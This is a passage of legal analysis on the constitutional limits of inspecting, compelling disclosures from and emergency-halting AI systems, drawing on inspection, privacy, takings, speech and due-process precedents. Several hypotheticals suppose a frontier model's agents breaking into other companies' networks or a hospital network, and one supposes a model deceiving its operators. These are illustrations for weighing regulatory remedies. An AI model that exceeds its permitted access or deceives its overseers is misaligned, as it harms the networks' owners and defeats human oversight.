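Even if Congress regulated frontier developers closely enough for inspectors to enter without a warrant, the developers' users would probably keep their own privacy rights. The cases on closely regulated industries rely on a business owner's choice to enter the trade, and someone who asks a chatbot for help with a letter has made no comparable choice.

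A regulator would reply that bank examiners read customers' account records, and that inspectors read gun dealers' sales records, which name the buyers. But after *Miller*, bank customers had little privacy in their account records. *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* is a better guide for the hospital's patients, because the Court held there that a patient can reasonably expect a hospital not to give her test results to outsiders without her consent.

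Users' rights also make a subpoena a weaker way to get their conversations. In *Carpenter*, the Court said it had never held that the government may subpoena a business for records in which a suspect has a reasonable expectation of privacy. The developer cannot solve this by cooperating, just as the hotel clerk in *Stoner* could not consent to a search of a guest's room.

But both location cases were criminal investigations, and a safety regulator could argue that an inspection warrant based on a neutral plan is enough for its purposes. No court has decided this. One weakness of the argument is that conversations are personal, unlike the housing inspections in *Camara*. A judge would be more likely to approve a demand for conversations if the warrant barred inspectors from learning who the users were.

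Users rarely learn of a demand for their conversations in time to object, so an inspection statute should let the developer object on their behalf. Otherwise, a developer that wanted good relations with its regulator could hand over the conversations, and nobody would ask a judge to review the demand.

### The Stored Communications Act

Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986, partly because it feared that the Constitution might not protect messages stored on other people's computers. Under the Act, officials can get a customer's name, address and payment details with a subpoena, but they need a warrant under the rules of criminal procedure for the contents of recent messages. The Act's text lets them obtain some other stored content with a subpoena if they notify the customer, but in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) the Sixth Circuit held that the Constitution requires a warrant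 for a customer's emails.

Courts have not settled how the Stored Communications Act applies to chatbots. The Act covers services that let people send messages to each other and services that store or process data for the public. A chatbot seems to be the second kind, but the Act protects the contents of users' data on such a service only if the provider may look at the data solely to store or process it. If a developer also trains new models on its users' conversations, those conversations might not be protected, so a company's privacy policy could affect its users' rights against the government.

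If the Act applies, an inspection warrant probably does not satisfy it, because a judge can issue one without probable cause to suspect a crime. Congress could write an exception into a federal inspection law, but a state could not exempt its own inspectors from the Act. The Act also generally forbids covered providers to volunteer the contents of messages, so a developer could not show inspectors the conversations voluntarily unless an exception applied. The exceptions include the user's consent and emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury.

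The Act probably does not cover the hospital, which offers no such service to the public. Federal health privacy rules let a hospital give patient records to a health oversight agency for a legally authorised inspection. The health department could therefore lawfully see the scans, though it needs patients' names only to follow up individual cases.

### Inspecting without reading everyone's conversations

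Regulators can often answer their questions about a model without reading what users typed, or while reading very little of it.

| Method | What the inspector sees | What the inspector may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tests with invented prompts | The model's replies to the inspector's own questions | How people really use the model |
| Counts by the developer | Totals, such as how often a safety filter failed | Harms that nobody thought to count |
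| Random sample | Whole conversations of a few people | Very rare harms |
| Sample with names removed | Conversations without obvious identifiers | Patterns across one person's conversations |
| Review at the developer's office | Conversations on the developer's screens | Anything that needs long analysis elsewhere |

Suppose the developer's users hold 600 million conversations a month, and a regulator wants to know how often the model helps with a request it should refuse. If the true rate is 0.5%, a random sample of 10,000 conversations, or one in 60,000, will contain about 50 failures. The regulator can use it to estimate the rate to within roughly 0.14 percentage points 95% of the time. But if one conversation in ten million involves serious planning for an attack, the sample will almost certainly contain none of the roughly 60 such conversations that month.

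Sampling reduces the number of people affected, but the inspector reads the chosen conversations in full. The inspection would still be a search, because the *Chatrie* majority held that the Fourth Amendment applies no matter how little information the government obtains. Sampling would help the regulator argue that the search was reasonable, though.

Removing names protects people less than it appears to. In *Chatrie*, the police had location data on nine users before they had any names, and for three of them the data showed trips to or from places including homes, a school and a hospital. Conversations are harder to make anonymous than location data, because people mention their employers, their children and their neighbours. Software can delete the names but will often leave enough detail for a colleague to recognise the person.

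A developer can instead run the regulator's search on its own servers and report only totals. To check the totals, the regulator could use ordinary accounts to hold 500 test conversations that the search should find. If the search finds 430, the regulator knows that it catches about 86% of such conversations and can adjust the totals.

Reviewing conversations at the developer's office mainly prevents leaks and later reuse. If inspectors cannot take copies, the agency does not build up a collection that police could ask for years later.

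A careful statute would make inspectors start with invented prompts and totals, and turn to a sample of users' conversations only if those leave a specific question unanswered. Inspectors would need a criminal warrant to learn anyone's name. Legislators should also decide how long developers must keep conversations. In July 2025 Google moved its location records onto users' own devices, and says it can therefore no longer answer geofence warrants. If a developer did the same with conversations, inspectors would have nothing to sample. Requiring developers to keep conversations would help inspectors, but police could also obtain them and thieves could steal them.

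### When disclosing a trade secret becomes a taking

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Model weights and many training methods fit that description. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation, and the Supreme Court applied that rule to trade secrets in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984).

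Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data about its pesticides, which it submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency so that it could sell the products. Congress later let the agency publish much of this kind of data and use it to assess competitors' products. The Supreme Court held that Monsanto's trade secrets were property, and then considered what the company could reasonably have expected when it submitted them. From October 1972 to September 1978, the statute guaranteed confidentiality for data that a company marked as secret, so publishing data submitted in those years could be a taking. Monsanto had no claim for data submitted earlier, when there was no such guarantee, or later, when the statute expressly allowed these uses.

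Showing a secret to officials who keep it is therefore probably not a taking, because the secret keeps nearly all of its value to the owner. The government may have to pay compensation if it breaks a promise of secrecy by publishing the information or passing it to a competitor, but even then the developer usually cannot stop the disclosure under the Takings Clause. Monsanto had to sue for compensation afterwards, which would be a poor remedy for a developer whose weights were already on the internet.

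A legislature that announces in advance that it will publish everything may still have to pay compensation. In *Horne*, the raisin case, the Supreme Court described *Monsanto* as a case about a company that received a valuable benefit in return, a licence to sell dangerous chemicals. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies submit the ingredients of each brand and allowed the state to publish them. Permission to go on selling cigarettes was not enough of a benefit in return. A regulator would answer that AI models are more like pesticides than raisins. The developer would have a better claim over a model it trained before the law existed than over one it trained afterwards.

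### Confidentiality rules an inspection law needs

The federal Trade Secrets Act already makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authority, and the Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets from public requests. State agencies follow their own states' records laws, which vary. An inspection law for AI should add rules like these:

- The weights stay on the developer's machines. Inspectors may run the model there, and may take a copy only if a judge finds that no other test would work.
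- Nobody can use a public records request to get weights, training methods or detailed descriptions of safeguards.
- Before the agency releases anything that the developer has marked as secret, it gives the developer ten working days to go to court.
- Officials may use what they learn only to enforce the statute. They may not use it to build the government's own models, choose suppliers or advise a competitor.
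- Everyone who sees the secrets, including contractors, faces criminal penalties for leaking them and may not work for a rival developer for two years.
- The agency records who has seen each file, and destroys its copies on a fixed date unless a court case requires them.

A leak of safety methods could hurt the public more than the developer, because a list of the requests that a filter misses would show people how to get past it. But if the law made every test result secret, outsiders could not judge how well the developer or the regulator was doing its job. The statute should say from the start that the agency may publish a general description of the tests a model failed. Under *Monsanto*, that notice would weaken a developer's later claim for compensation.

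A promise of secrecy protects information only if the agency handles it carefully. California required charities to report their largest donors and promised to keep the reports confidential, but nearly 2,000 of them ended up on the attorney general's website. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down the requirement as a burden on the right of association, partly because the state hardly ever used the reports to start investigations. An AI regulator should not collect lists of users, or of employees who raise concerns, just because they might be useful one day.

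### When the government may make a company speak

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Companies seldom defeat an ordinary demand for existing records by arguing that it compels speech. The argument is more promising when a law makes them write something, such as a risk assessment.

Courts review some required disclosures leniently under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). A lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs, and the Supreme Court let Ohio require him to disclose that. The government may require a business to state purely factual and uncontroversial information about its own services if the requirement is reasonably related to a public interest and not unduly burdensome. Laws that compel other statements must usually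 pass intermediate scrutiny, which requires a reasonable fit between the law and a substantial interest, or strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law.

How strictly a court reviews a disclosure law can depend on whom the information is about. In *DoorDash, Inc. v. City of New York* (2026), the Second Circuit considered a New York City law that made food delivery apps give restaurants each customer's name, phone number, email address, delivery address and order. The city did not dispute on appeal that the law regulated speech, but argued for lenient review. The judges disagreed because the law required facts about the apps' customers rather than facts about the apps' own service, such as the commissions they charge and how they rank restaurants. The law failed intermediate scrutiny because it presumed that customers consented and made them opt out again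 with every order.

A rule requiring a developer to report whether its model can break into a computer network has a good claim to lenient review, because the report describes the developer's own product. The government would have to meet a stricter test to require a report on which users asked about pathogens, because that report describes customers. The government has a far stronger interest in preventing an attack than in helping restaurants advertise, but it would still need to show why it required so many names. In the Wheely case, a judge upheld mandatory trip reports, but those reports did not include what passengers said.

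Courts can apply strict scrutiny even to a required report about a company's own conduct if the company must give opinions on contested subjects. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that required large social media companies to tell the attorney general, twice a year, whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The court held that these parts of the law probably violated the First Amendment, because a company that defines hate speech is taking a position on a political controversy. California later agreed not to enforce those parts.

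The state frontier laws mostly avoid this problem, since nobody seriously disputes that mass casualties are bad. But they require developers to give judgements about risk as well as facts. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, also in 2024, the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California rule that made online businesses assess whether their products might expose children to harmful material. The court objected that the state was making companies judge the harm in lawful content.

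A developer could make the same argument about a requirement to assess whether its model spreads "misinformation" or shows political bias. It would find it harder to object to a requirement to report how often the model completed a simulated cyberattack. Legislators who want to avoid the argument should ask for test methods and results, and leave conclusions about acceptable risk to officials.

### Inspecting the records of people who make sexual images

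Federal law requires producers of sexually explicit images to keep proof of each performer's age. Judge Smith (2015) described the inspections of these records in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Attorney General United States of America*, an opinion that the Third Circuit later vacated. Investigators could enter without notice, but no more than once every four months unless they reasonably suspected a violation. A producer who refused an inspection could go to prison for up to five years. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) carried out 29 inspections before closing the programme in early 2008.

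In the replacement opinion, *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Attorney General United States* (2016), the court held that inspecting these records without a warrant was unconstitutional. The trade was not closely regulated, because nobody needed a licence and an artist could pick up a camera and begin. Surprise inspections were also unnecessary. FBI agents had testified that a producer was very unlikely to manage to assemble the records on short notice, and the bureau had announced nearly a third of its inspections in advance with no reports of forgery. The court did not need to decide whether the four-month limit was an adequate substitute for a warrant.

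The same reasoning applies to a frontier developer's old evaluation records, but not to its running model, which staff could change in minutes. The ruling also suggests that regulators can do their work under a warrant requirement. The U.S. Department of Justice (2016) told Congress that inspection warrants would not hamper effective inspections of the records at issue in the ruling.

The Third Circuit also sent the record-keeping law back for review under strict scrutiny, because it applied only to sexual images. In 2020 the court upheld the law on its face but barred the government from enforcing it against a few artists, educators and others, whose work had little to do with the exploitation of children (U.S. Department of Justice, 2021). In 2025 the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny to a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites, so a court might review the record-keeping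 law less strictly today. A reporting law that covered every chatbot would be open to the same kind of individual challenge, and the bicycle shop could argue that its questions about delivery have nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

### Whether halting a model is a prior restraint

A prior restraint is a government order that forbids speech before it occurs. Courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional, and in the Pentagon Papers case of 1971 the government failed to stop two newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. A developer whose model the government had halted could argue that the order blocked the model's speech, or stopped the public from reading what it would have written.

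A model's replies may not be the developer's speech, because nobody at the company chooses the words of a particular reply. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the output of Character.AI's chatbots was speech. Users may have a better claim than developers, because the First Amendment also protects the right to receive information. Neither would have much of a claim over the hospital's diagnostic model, which moves scans up a queue, because stopping it would be more like shutting down equipment than suppressing speech.

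The closest Supreme Court precedent is *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). Congress had barred app stores and hosting companies from distributing or supporting TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. If TikTok closed, about 170 million American users would lose a place to speak. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied and unanimously upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny. Congress's purpose was to keep a foreign adversary from collecting Americans' data, and this was unrelated to the content of the videos. The Court did not treat the law as a prior restraint, and it stressed that its ruling was narrow.

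The case would help the government most if it halted the frontier developer's model because the model's agents were breaking into other companies' networks. That reason concerns what the agents do and would apply whatever they wrote. The government would have a harder time if it objected to what the model tells people. Even instructions for making a pathogen are words, so a court would probably want strong evidence of danger and evidence that blocking only those replies would not work. An order halting a model for mocking the president would almost certainly fail.

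The argument that the government is imposing a prior restraint is strongest when it stops a developer from publishing a model's weights for anyone to download. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held that export rules requiring a licence to publish encryption software were a prior restraint on a mathematician's speech. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules and the court never issued a new ruling. Weights are harder to describe as expression than source code is, because programmers use code to communicate with each other as well as with computers, while nobody can read a model's weights like a text.

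Requiring approval before any model is released would raise a related problem if a court treated models as speech. When states licensed films, the Supreme Court required them to decide quickly, go to court themselves if they wanted to ban a film, and prove their case there. An AI licensing law with published safety standards, a firm deadline and a quick route to a judge would be much safer from constitutional challenge than one that let an official withhold approval on public-interest grounds.

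### Inspections and sanctions as punishment

Officials may not use otherwise lawful powers to punish a company for its speech. A company that claims retaliation must generally show that its speech was protected, that the government's action would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a reason for the action. The government can win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let the gun-rights group sue a New York financial regulator. The group alleged that she had pressed insurers to cut ties with it and had offered to overlook one insurer's unrelated violations in exchange for its help.

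Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the main test of this principle for an AI company. According to the Congressional Research Service, the dispute reportedly arose partly because Anthropic wanted to stop the government from using its models for mass domestic surveillance. On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products permanently, and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record for these actions "slim" in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026).

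Fortune (2026) reported that on 27 August Judge Lin ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on the use of AI. According to MeriTalk, a news service on government technology, she also found due process violations and permanently blocked the designation, but left the Pentagon free to choose a different AI supplier by lawful means.

The Pentagon had made a parallel designation under another procurement statute. Companies challenge designations under that statute directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the designation, in an order reproduced in *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to the Civil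 Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of new technology was the Secretary's responsibility, and that the Secretary had broken no statutory or constitutional limit.

The two rulings don't formally conflict, because they concern different designations under different statutes, but the courts treated the government's reasons very differently. The appeals court's decision has more weight as precedent, since it binds later panels of that court, while Judge Lin's binds only the parties. In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the technology trade association CCIA criticises the September ruling for widening what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaving contractors uncertain. Anthropic has asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that companies could otherwise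 be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicts that the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Even if the September ruling stands, it is a weaker precedent for a safety regulator than for the Pentagon. Courts give the government a good deal of freedom in choosing its own suppliers, especially for the military. An agency that inspects or halts a product is using power over a private company that never asked to deal with it, so a court should be more willing to look for a hidden motive.

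A fixed inspection schedule also makes retaliation easier to detect. Suppose the law requires inspections of the frontier developer every March and September, and its chief executive criticises the administration in October. If inspectors arrive the next March, the developer has no case, but if they arrive in November and no incident has occurred, the agency will have to explain why. When an agency can order extra assessments at any time, as under the FRONTIER Act, the developer has no schedule to compare them with. Congress should make the agency record its reasons before each extra assessment and let the developer show them to a judge.

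## When the government may halt first and hold the hearing afterwards

An agency that may inspect an AI system does not automatically have the power to shut it down. Workplace safety law, for example, separates these powers. If the OSHA inspector whom Bill Barlow turned away had got inside and found a deadly hazard, he still could not have closed the firm. He would have warned the workers and the employer, and the agency would have had to ask a federal judge to stop the work. Mine inspectors can order miners out on their own authority, but only because Congress gave them that power in a separate section of the mine safety law.

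In October 1906, Chicago health inspectors told a cold-storage company to hand over 47 barrels of poultry that they believed had gone bad. The company refused, so the inspectors stopped its whole business, preventing it from taking in goods or returning the roughly $2 million worth of food it was storing for customers. The city's ordinance let inspectors enter warehouses and destroy rotten food, but it did not let them close a warehouse. In *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that the stoppage seemed "arbitrary and wholly indefensible". The remark was not a ruling, because the company had dropped that complaint to get a decision on the ordinance itself. An AI regulator would make the same mistake if it suspended a frontier developer's model to force the developer to hand over its evaluation records.

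A halt aimed at one company also requires a factual finding about that company's system, though not necessarily a finding of fault. The Chicago inspectors had to be right that the chicken was spoiled, but it didn't matter who had let it spoil. A regulator could likewise halt the hospital's diagnostic model if that model was missing bleeds, but not because of a general worry that such models can fail. If the halt is a punishment, the regulator must also have grounds to think the company was at fault.

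### How courts decide whether the hearing can wait

George Eldridge had received federal disability payments since 1968. In 1972 a state agency wrote to him that he seemed to have recovered, and it considered his written reply before deciding to end the payments. He could get a full hearing only after they had stopped. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this procedure satisfied due process and set out three factors that judges still weigh: the private interest at stake, the risk that the procedure will lead to a mistake (including how much extra safeguards would reduce that risk), and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

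All three factors favoured the government in Eldridge's case. Disabled workers generally needed the money less urgently than people on welfare, and a worker who won his hearing would get back pay. The decision to end benefits depended on doctors' reports, so an earlier hearing was unlikely to make it much more accurate. Holding a hearing before every termination would also have been expensive.

The frontier developer has a stronger case for a prior hearing than Eldridge had. If all of its $6 billion in annual revenue depended on the halted model, it would lose about $16 million a day. It would probably never recover that money, because the federal government is rarely liable for revenue lost to a mistaken regulatory order. The risk of error depends on what the regulator has to decide. Deciding whether a model completed a published hacking test is much like answering the questions put to Eldridge's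 doctors. A prediction that the model might one day deceive its operators is far more open to dispute, and a hearing would help more.

The developer is also entitled to a hearing only if it has a protected interest at stake. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court treated a harness-racing trainer's licence as property because New York could suspend it only after a satisfactory showing of wrongdoing. A statute that let officials refuse approval for any reason might give a developer no comparable interest in an unreleased model, which is why Mark and Scher's advice to define the entitlement matters.

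### Food, vitamins and strip mines

Emergencies are the main exception to the rule that the hearing comes first, and the poultry case is one of the oldest examples. The company argued there was no emergency, because the poultry could have stayed frozen until a hearing. The Court answered that a legislature may decide whether food inspectors should wait. The owner could sue afterwards, and the officials would then have to convince a jury that the food had been unfit to eat.

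The U.S. Supreme Court extended this reasoning in *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950) to Nutrilite, a food supplement that officials never claimed was dangerous. They objected to its sales booklet, which they thought misled customers. One edition listed deafness, asthma and ulcers among the ailments that Nutrilite had "cured or greatly helped". Between September and December 1948, the government seized shipments eleven times without first giving the distributor a hearing. The Court allowed this because each seizure began a lawsuit in which the distributor could get a full hearing. It added that Congress may treat misleading labels as no less urgent than poison.

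Justice Jackson, dissenting, pointed to the trial court's finding that officials had brought so many cases to harass the distributor and damage its business before any trial. The majority did not address that finding. A regulator should be careful about relying on *Ewing* to halt an AI system, because the officials in that case could only recommend seizures to the Attorney General, who decided whether to go to court. The seizures also left the company free to sell the product under a different booklet.

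The federal strip-mining law of 1977 is a closer model. It required the Secretary of the Interior to stop all or part of a mine immediately if an inspection revealed an imminent danger to the public. Congress had in mind the 1972 flood at Buffalo Creek, West Virginia, where a dam of coal waste collapsed, killing 124 people and leaving 4,000 homeless. If a mine operator asked for temporary relief, the government had to answer within five days. A stop order expired after 30 days unless the government held a public hearing at or near the mine.

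In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Recl. Assn* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a trial judge's decision to block orders that halted surface mining before a hearing. The judge had blocked them partly because reviewers had overturned three orders against one company, which had lost a lot of money. He also wanted requests for relief answered within 24 hours. The justices thought the three reversals showed that the review process worked, though they left open how they would rule on a pattern of abuse. They also rejected the 24-hour deadline, since there was no sign that the government would need the full five days it was allowed, and nobody had shown that one day was feasible.

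The Court upheld the law largely because it defined danger precisely. An imminent danger was a condition or practice that could reasonably be expected to cause substantial physical harm to people outside the mine before anyone could fix the problem. An AI statute could borrow that definition almost word for word. Because the definition covers only harm likely to occur before a fix, regulators would have little reason to halt a whole model if its developer could block the dangerous function within an hour.

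### Drivers, trainers and a bank president

Donald Montrym refused a breath test after a collision in Acton, Massachusetts, in May 1976. State law required a 90-day suspension of his driving licence. The registrar imposed it on 7 June, five days after a court dismissed the drunk-driving charge. In *Mackey v. Montrym* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the suspension without a prior hearing by five votes to four. It accepted that the state could never fully compensate a driver for a mistaken suspension, but a driver could get a hearing immediately by walking into one of the registrar's offices. Before acting, the state needed only a reasonably reliable basis for believing the facts. A sworn report by the arresting officer, endorsed by a second officer who had seen the refusal, was enough.

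On the same day, the Court ruled for John Barchi, a racehorse trainer. New York had suspended him for 15 days after his horse tested positive for a drug, although he had passed two lie-detector tests. The Court held that the state could suspend him before a hearing, because an expert had reported the drug and the rules presumed that a trainer whose horse was drugged was at least negligent. But state law set no date for the later hearing and gave officials another 30 days after it to decide. The suspension was unconstitutional because a trainer was as likely as not to serve all of it before the state had to prove anything.

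*Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988) shows how long the government may take to reach a decision when its evidence is strong. A grand jury had indicted the president of a small bank in Kanawha, Iowa, for making false statements to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. The FDIC suspended him and scheduled a hearing for 19 days after his request. The law gave it up to 90 days from the request to reach a decision. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that this was not too long, because the grand jury, an independent body, had already found probable cause, the indictment had already harmed his reputation, and a rushed decision might be a bad one for him as well as for depositors.

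### What an AI regulator would have to show

These cases require urgency, a reliable basis for acting and a prompt hearing afterwards. The Court has interpreted urgency loosely, even when the government had time for a short hearing first. New York suspended Barchi 16 days after telling him about the drug test, Massachusetts suspended Montrym 23 days after he refused the breath test, and the FDIC suspended the bank president 41 days after his indictment.

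An AI regulator should not expect as much patience from the courts. Massachusetts feared that drunk drivers would flood the registrar with hearing requests as a delaying tactic, but there are only about a dozen frontier developers. If the regulator learns of a danger and waits three weeks to act, a judge could fairly ask why it did not spend one afternoon listening to the developer. Even when it must act the same day, it can usually telephone the developer first. Barchi had several chances to tell investigators his side, and the Court counted that in the state's favour.

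A reliable basis for a halt requires more than a single official's opinion. The strongest evidence against the developer would be its own incident report, followed by test results from a laboratory that does not work for the official who wants the halt. Such a laboratory would have roughly the same role as the grand jury in Iowa.

Repeating a test is the kind of extra safeguard that *Mathews* requires judges to consider. Suppose a regulator tests the main model of each of 12 developers four times a year, and the test wrongly signals danger 2% of the time. That makes 48 tests and about one false alarm a year. If a second laboratory with the same error rate must confirm each alarm, and the two laboratories' mistakes are unrelated, a false alarm would be confirmed only about once in 50 years. The second test might take a day. That delay would be too long if the model's agents were already attacking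 a hospital network, but not if the regulator was worried about what a customer might do next month.

In how soon it is owed a hearing, the developer resembles Barchi more than the bank president. No grand jury has accused it, so the damage to its reputation would come from the halt itself. A later ruling could not undo the losses from a mistaken halt, and 90 days would cost about $1.5 billion. A statute that set no deadline for the hearing would probably be unconstitutional, and a court might well find 90 days too long for a company whose main product was off the market.

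An agency that lacks the power to issue emergency orders, or doubts its evidence, can ask a federal judge for a temporary restraining order. In an emergency the judge can issue one within hours and without hearing the company, but it normally lasts no more than 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause. This route greatly weakens most due process objections, because a neutral judge decides before the system is halted. It also weakens the case for giving an agency its own emergency powers, because Congress would need to explain why officials might not have time to call a judge.

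### Pausing a whole class of models

A rule that pauses every model of a certain kind does not require a hearing for each company. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), Colorado officials had raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40%, and a property owner complained that it had not been heard. The Supreme Court ruled against the owner because everyone was in the same position, and people who dislike a general rule can respond by voting. Seven years earlier, in *Londoner v. Denver*, the Court had required a hearing for landowners charged for the paving of a street, because the charge depended on how much each plot benefited.

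A pause on all models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would affect only a handful of companies, but it would still be a general rule because the threshold does not depend on a judgement about any one of them. A pause on "any model whose agents have entered another company's network without permission" would look general but depend on disputed facts about one or two developers, who should get a hearing on whether the description fits them.

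Congress could impose a general pause by statute. An agency with the authority to impose one would usually have to publish a draft rule and invite comments first. It can skip that step for good cause, but courts read the exception narrowly.

Companies subject to a general pause might claim that the government had taken their property and owed them compensation. The main precedent is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). To protect the clarity of Lake Tahoe, a planning agency stopped most building on sensitive land for 32 months while it wrote a new plan. Landowners argued that the pause was automatically a taking because they had lost all use of their land while it lasted. The Court disagreed, six to three, partly because it worried that an automatic rule would push officials into hasty planning. But it suggested that courts should be especially sceptical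 of pauses longer than a year.

When no automatic rule settles whether the government has taken property, judges look at how much the owner lost, whether the government upset the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and what kind of action it took. In *Hodel* the Court refused to apply these factors to a whole statute and told mine owners to bring claims about particular pieces of land. A developer would likewise have to show how a pause affected a particular model.

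Delay matters much more for a model than for land. The plots at Lake Tahoe were still there after a 32-month pause, while a frontier model might be obsolete within a year, so even a much shorter pause could destroy nearly all its commercial value. But the Supreme Court has said that owners of commercial goods should expect new regulation to make their goods worthless occasionally, and it has been more protective of land. A three-month pause on releasing new models would probably not require compensation. Developers would have a serious claim if the government imposed a two-year shutdown on models already on sale, particularly if it had allowed their release.

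### Holding a system still during an inspection

Federal law lets the FDA order food held in place when an officer has reason to believe that it is contaminated or mislabelled. The hold requires a senior official's approval and normally lasts no more than 20 days, or 30 if the agency needs longer to begin a court case. If the owner appeals, the order lapses unless the agency offers an informal hearing and rules within five days. The FDA has a similar power over medical devices that it finds during inspections, and that power would cover copies of the diagnostic model at the vendor's premises.

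For software, the equivalent is an order to freeze the version being tested. The frontier developer could keep selling its model during a two-week freeze, so the freeze would cost it far less than a two-week halt. The order should allow urgent security fixes, provided the developer keeps a copy of the old version. A freeze at the hospital would be even easier, because the vendor sends updates only twice a year.

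If the regulator instead holds back an unreleased model, the developer loses sales but no existing customers lose access. Officials could keep renewing the hold, however, and five consecutive 20-day holds would keep a model off the market for 100 days without anyone having found it dangerous. A statute should therefore allow only one hold per inspection, with a fixed end date, and require the evidence needed for an emergency order before any further delay.

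### Emergency orders against one company

Air safety law treats whether there is an emergency and whether the company is in the wrong as separate questions. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can suspend an airline's or a manufacturer's certificate at once if it finds an emergency. The company then has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review that finding. The board must rule within five days, and if it finds no emergency, the company can keep operating while it appeals the suspension.

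The FAA has also used its power against a product. In May 1979 an engine tore off a DC-10 as it left Chicago, and the crash killed 273 people. On 6 June the agency suspended the aircraft's design certificate, which grounded every DC-10 in the United States, including those of airlines that had done nothing wrong. It lifted the order 37 days later. Investigators blamed the crash mainly on damage that American Airlines mechanics had caused when they removed the engine for maintenance. After an AI accident, a regulator could similarly struggle to tell whether the model or the way one customer used it was at fault, and it would have to choose whom to halt before it knew.

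The table sets out the deadlines in these schemes.

| Power | What stops | When the owner gets a hearing or ruling | How long the halt can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strip-mine order | All or part of a mine | Ruling on temporary relief within 5 days | 30 days without a public hearing |
| Aviation emergency order | Use of a certificate | Ruling on the emergency within 5 days | Full appeal decided within 60 days |
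| FDA food detention | A batch of food | Ruling within 5 days of an appeal | 30 days |
| Bank officer's suspension | One person's job | Decision within 90 days | Until the criminal case ends |
| Massachusetts licence suspension | One person's driving | Immediate hearing | 90 days |
| New York trainer's suspension (struck down) | One person's work | No deadline for a hearing | 15 days in Barchi's case |

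The three schemes most like an AI halt all require some ruling within five days. An AI statute could reasonably require someone outside the agency to decide within five days whether there is an emergency, and let the order expire after 30 days unless the agency has proved its case at a full hearing. Under the earlier revenue assumption, a mistaken halt would then cost the developer up to about $82 million before the first ruling, which is a good reason to let the developer ask for a faster decision.

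### Penalties that nobody dares to risk

A right to a hearing does little for a company that must risk ruinous penalties to get one. Mike and Chantell Sackett put dirt and rock on their plot near Priest Lake, Idaho, to build a house. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided that the plot was protected wetland and ordered them to restore it. The government claimed that they could owe up to $75,000 for each day they disobeyed, half of it for violating the order itself. The agency also maintained that they could not challenge the order in court until it chose to sue them. If they had disobeyed for 100 days while waiting for that suit, they could have owed as much as $7.5 million.

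In *Sackett v. EPA* (2012), the Supreme Court unanimously let the couple sue at once. It relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging federal agencies, and did not decide what due process requires. A company that received an AI halt order could probably sue immediately under the same law, unless Congress sent challenges elsewhere or closed off early review.

*General Electric v. Jackson* (2010) helps the government argue that the Constitution lets Congress bar a company from challenging an order in court before the order is enforced. General Electric challenged a law that let the EPA order companies to clean up toxic waste and barred them from suing first. A company that disobeyed faced daily fines and up to three times the cost of the cleanup. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the law because only a judge could impose the penalties, and only on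 a company that had refused wilfully and without sufficient cause. The court also held that due process does not protect a company against a fall in its share price or reputation after an order.

Part of the argument for the cleanup law would not apply to a similar law for AI. A company that obeyed a cleanup order could later ask the government to repay its costs if the order was wrong. A developer that obeyed a mistaken halt would have no such fund, so complying first and arguing later would be a much worse choice. Congress could fix this by letting a court rule within days, or by giving developers a right to compensation for halts that turn out to have had no reasonable basis.

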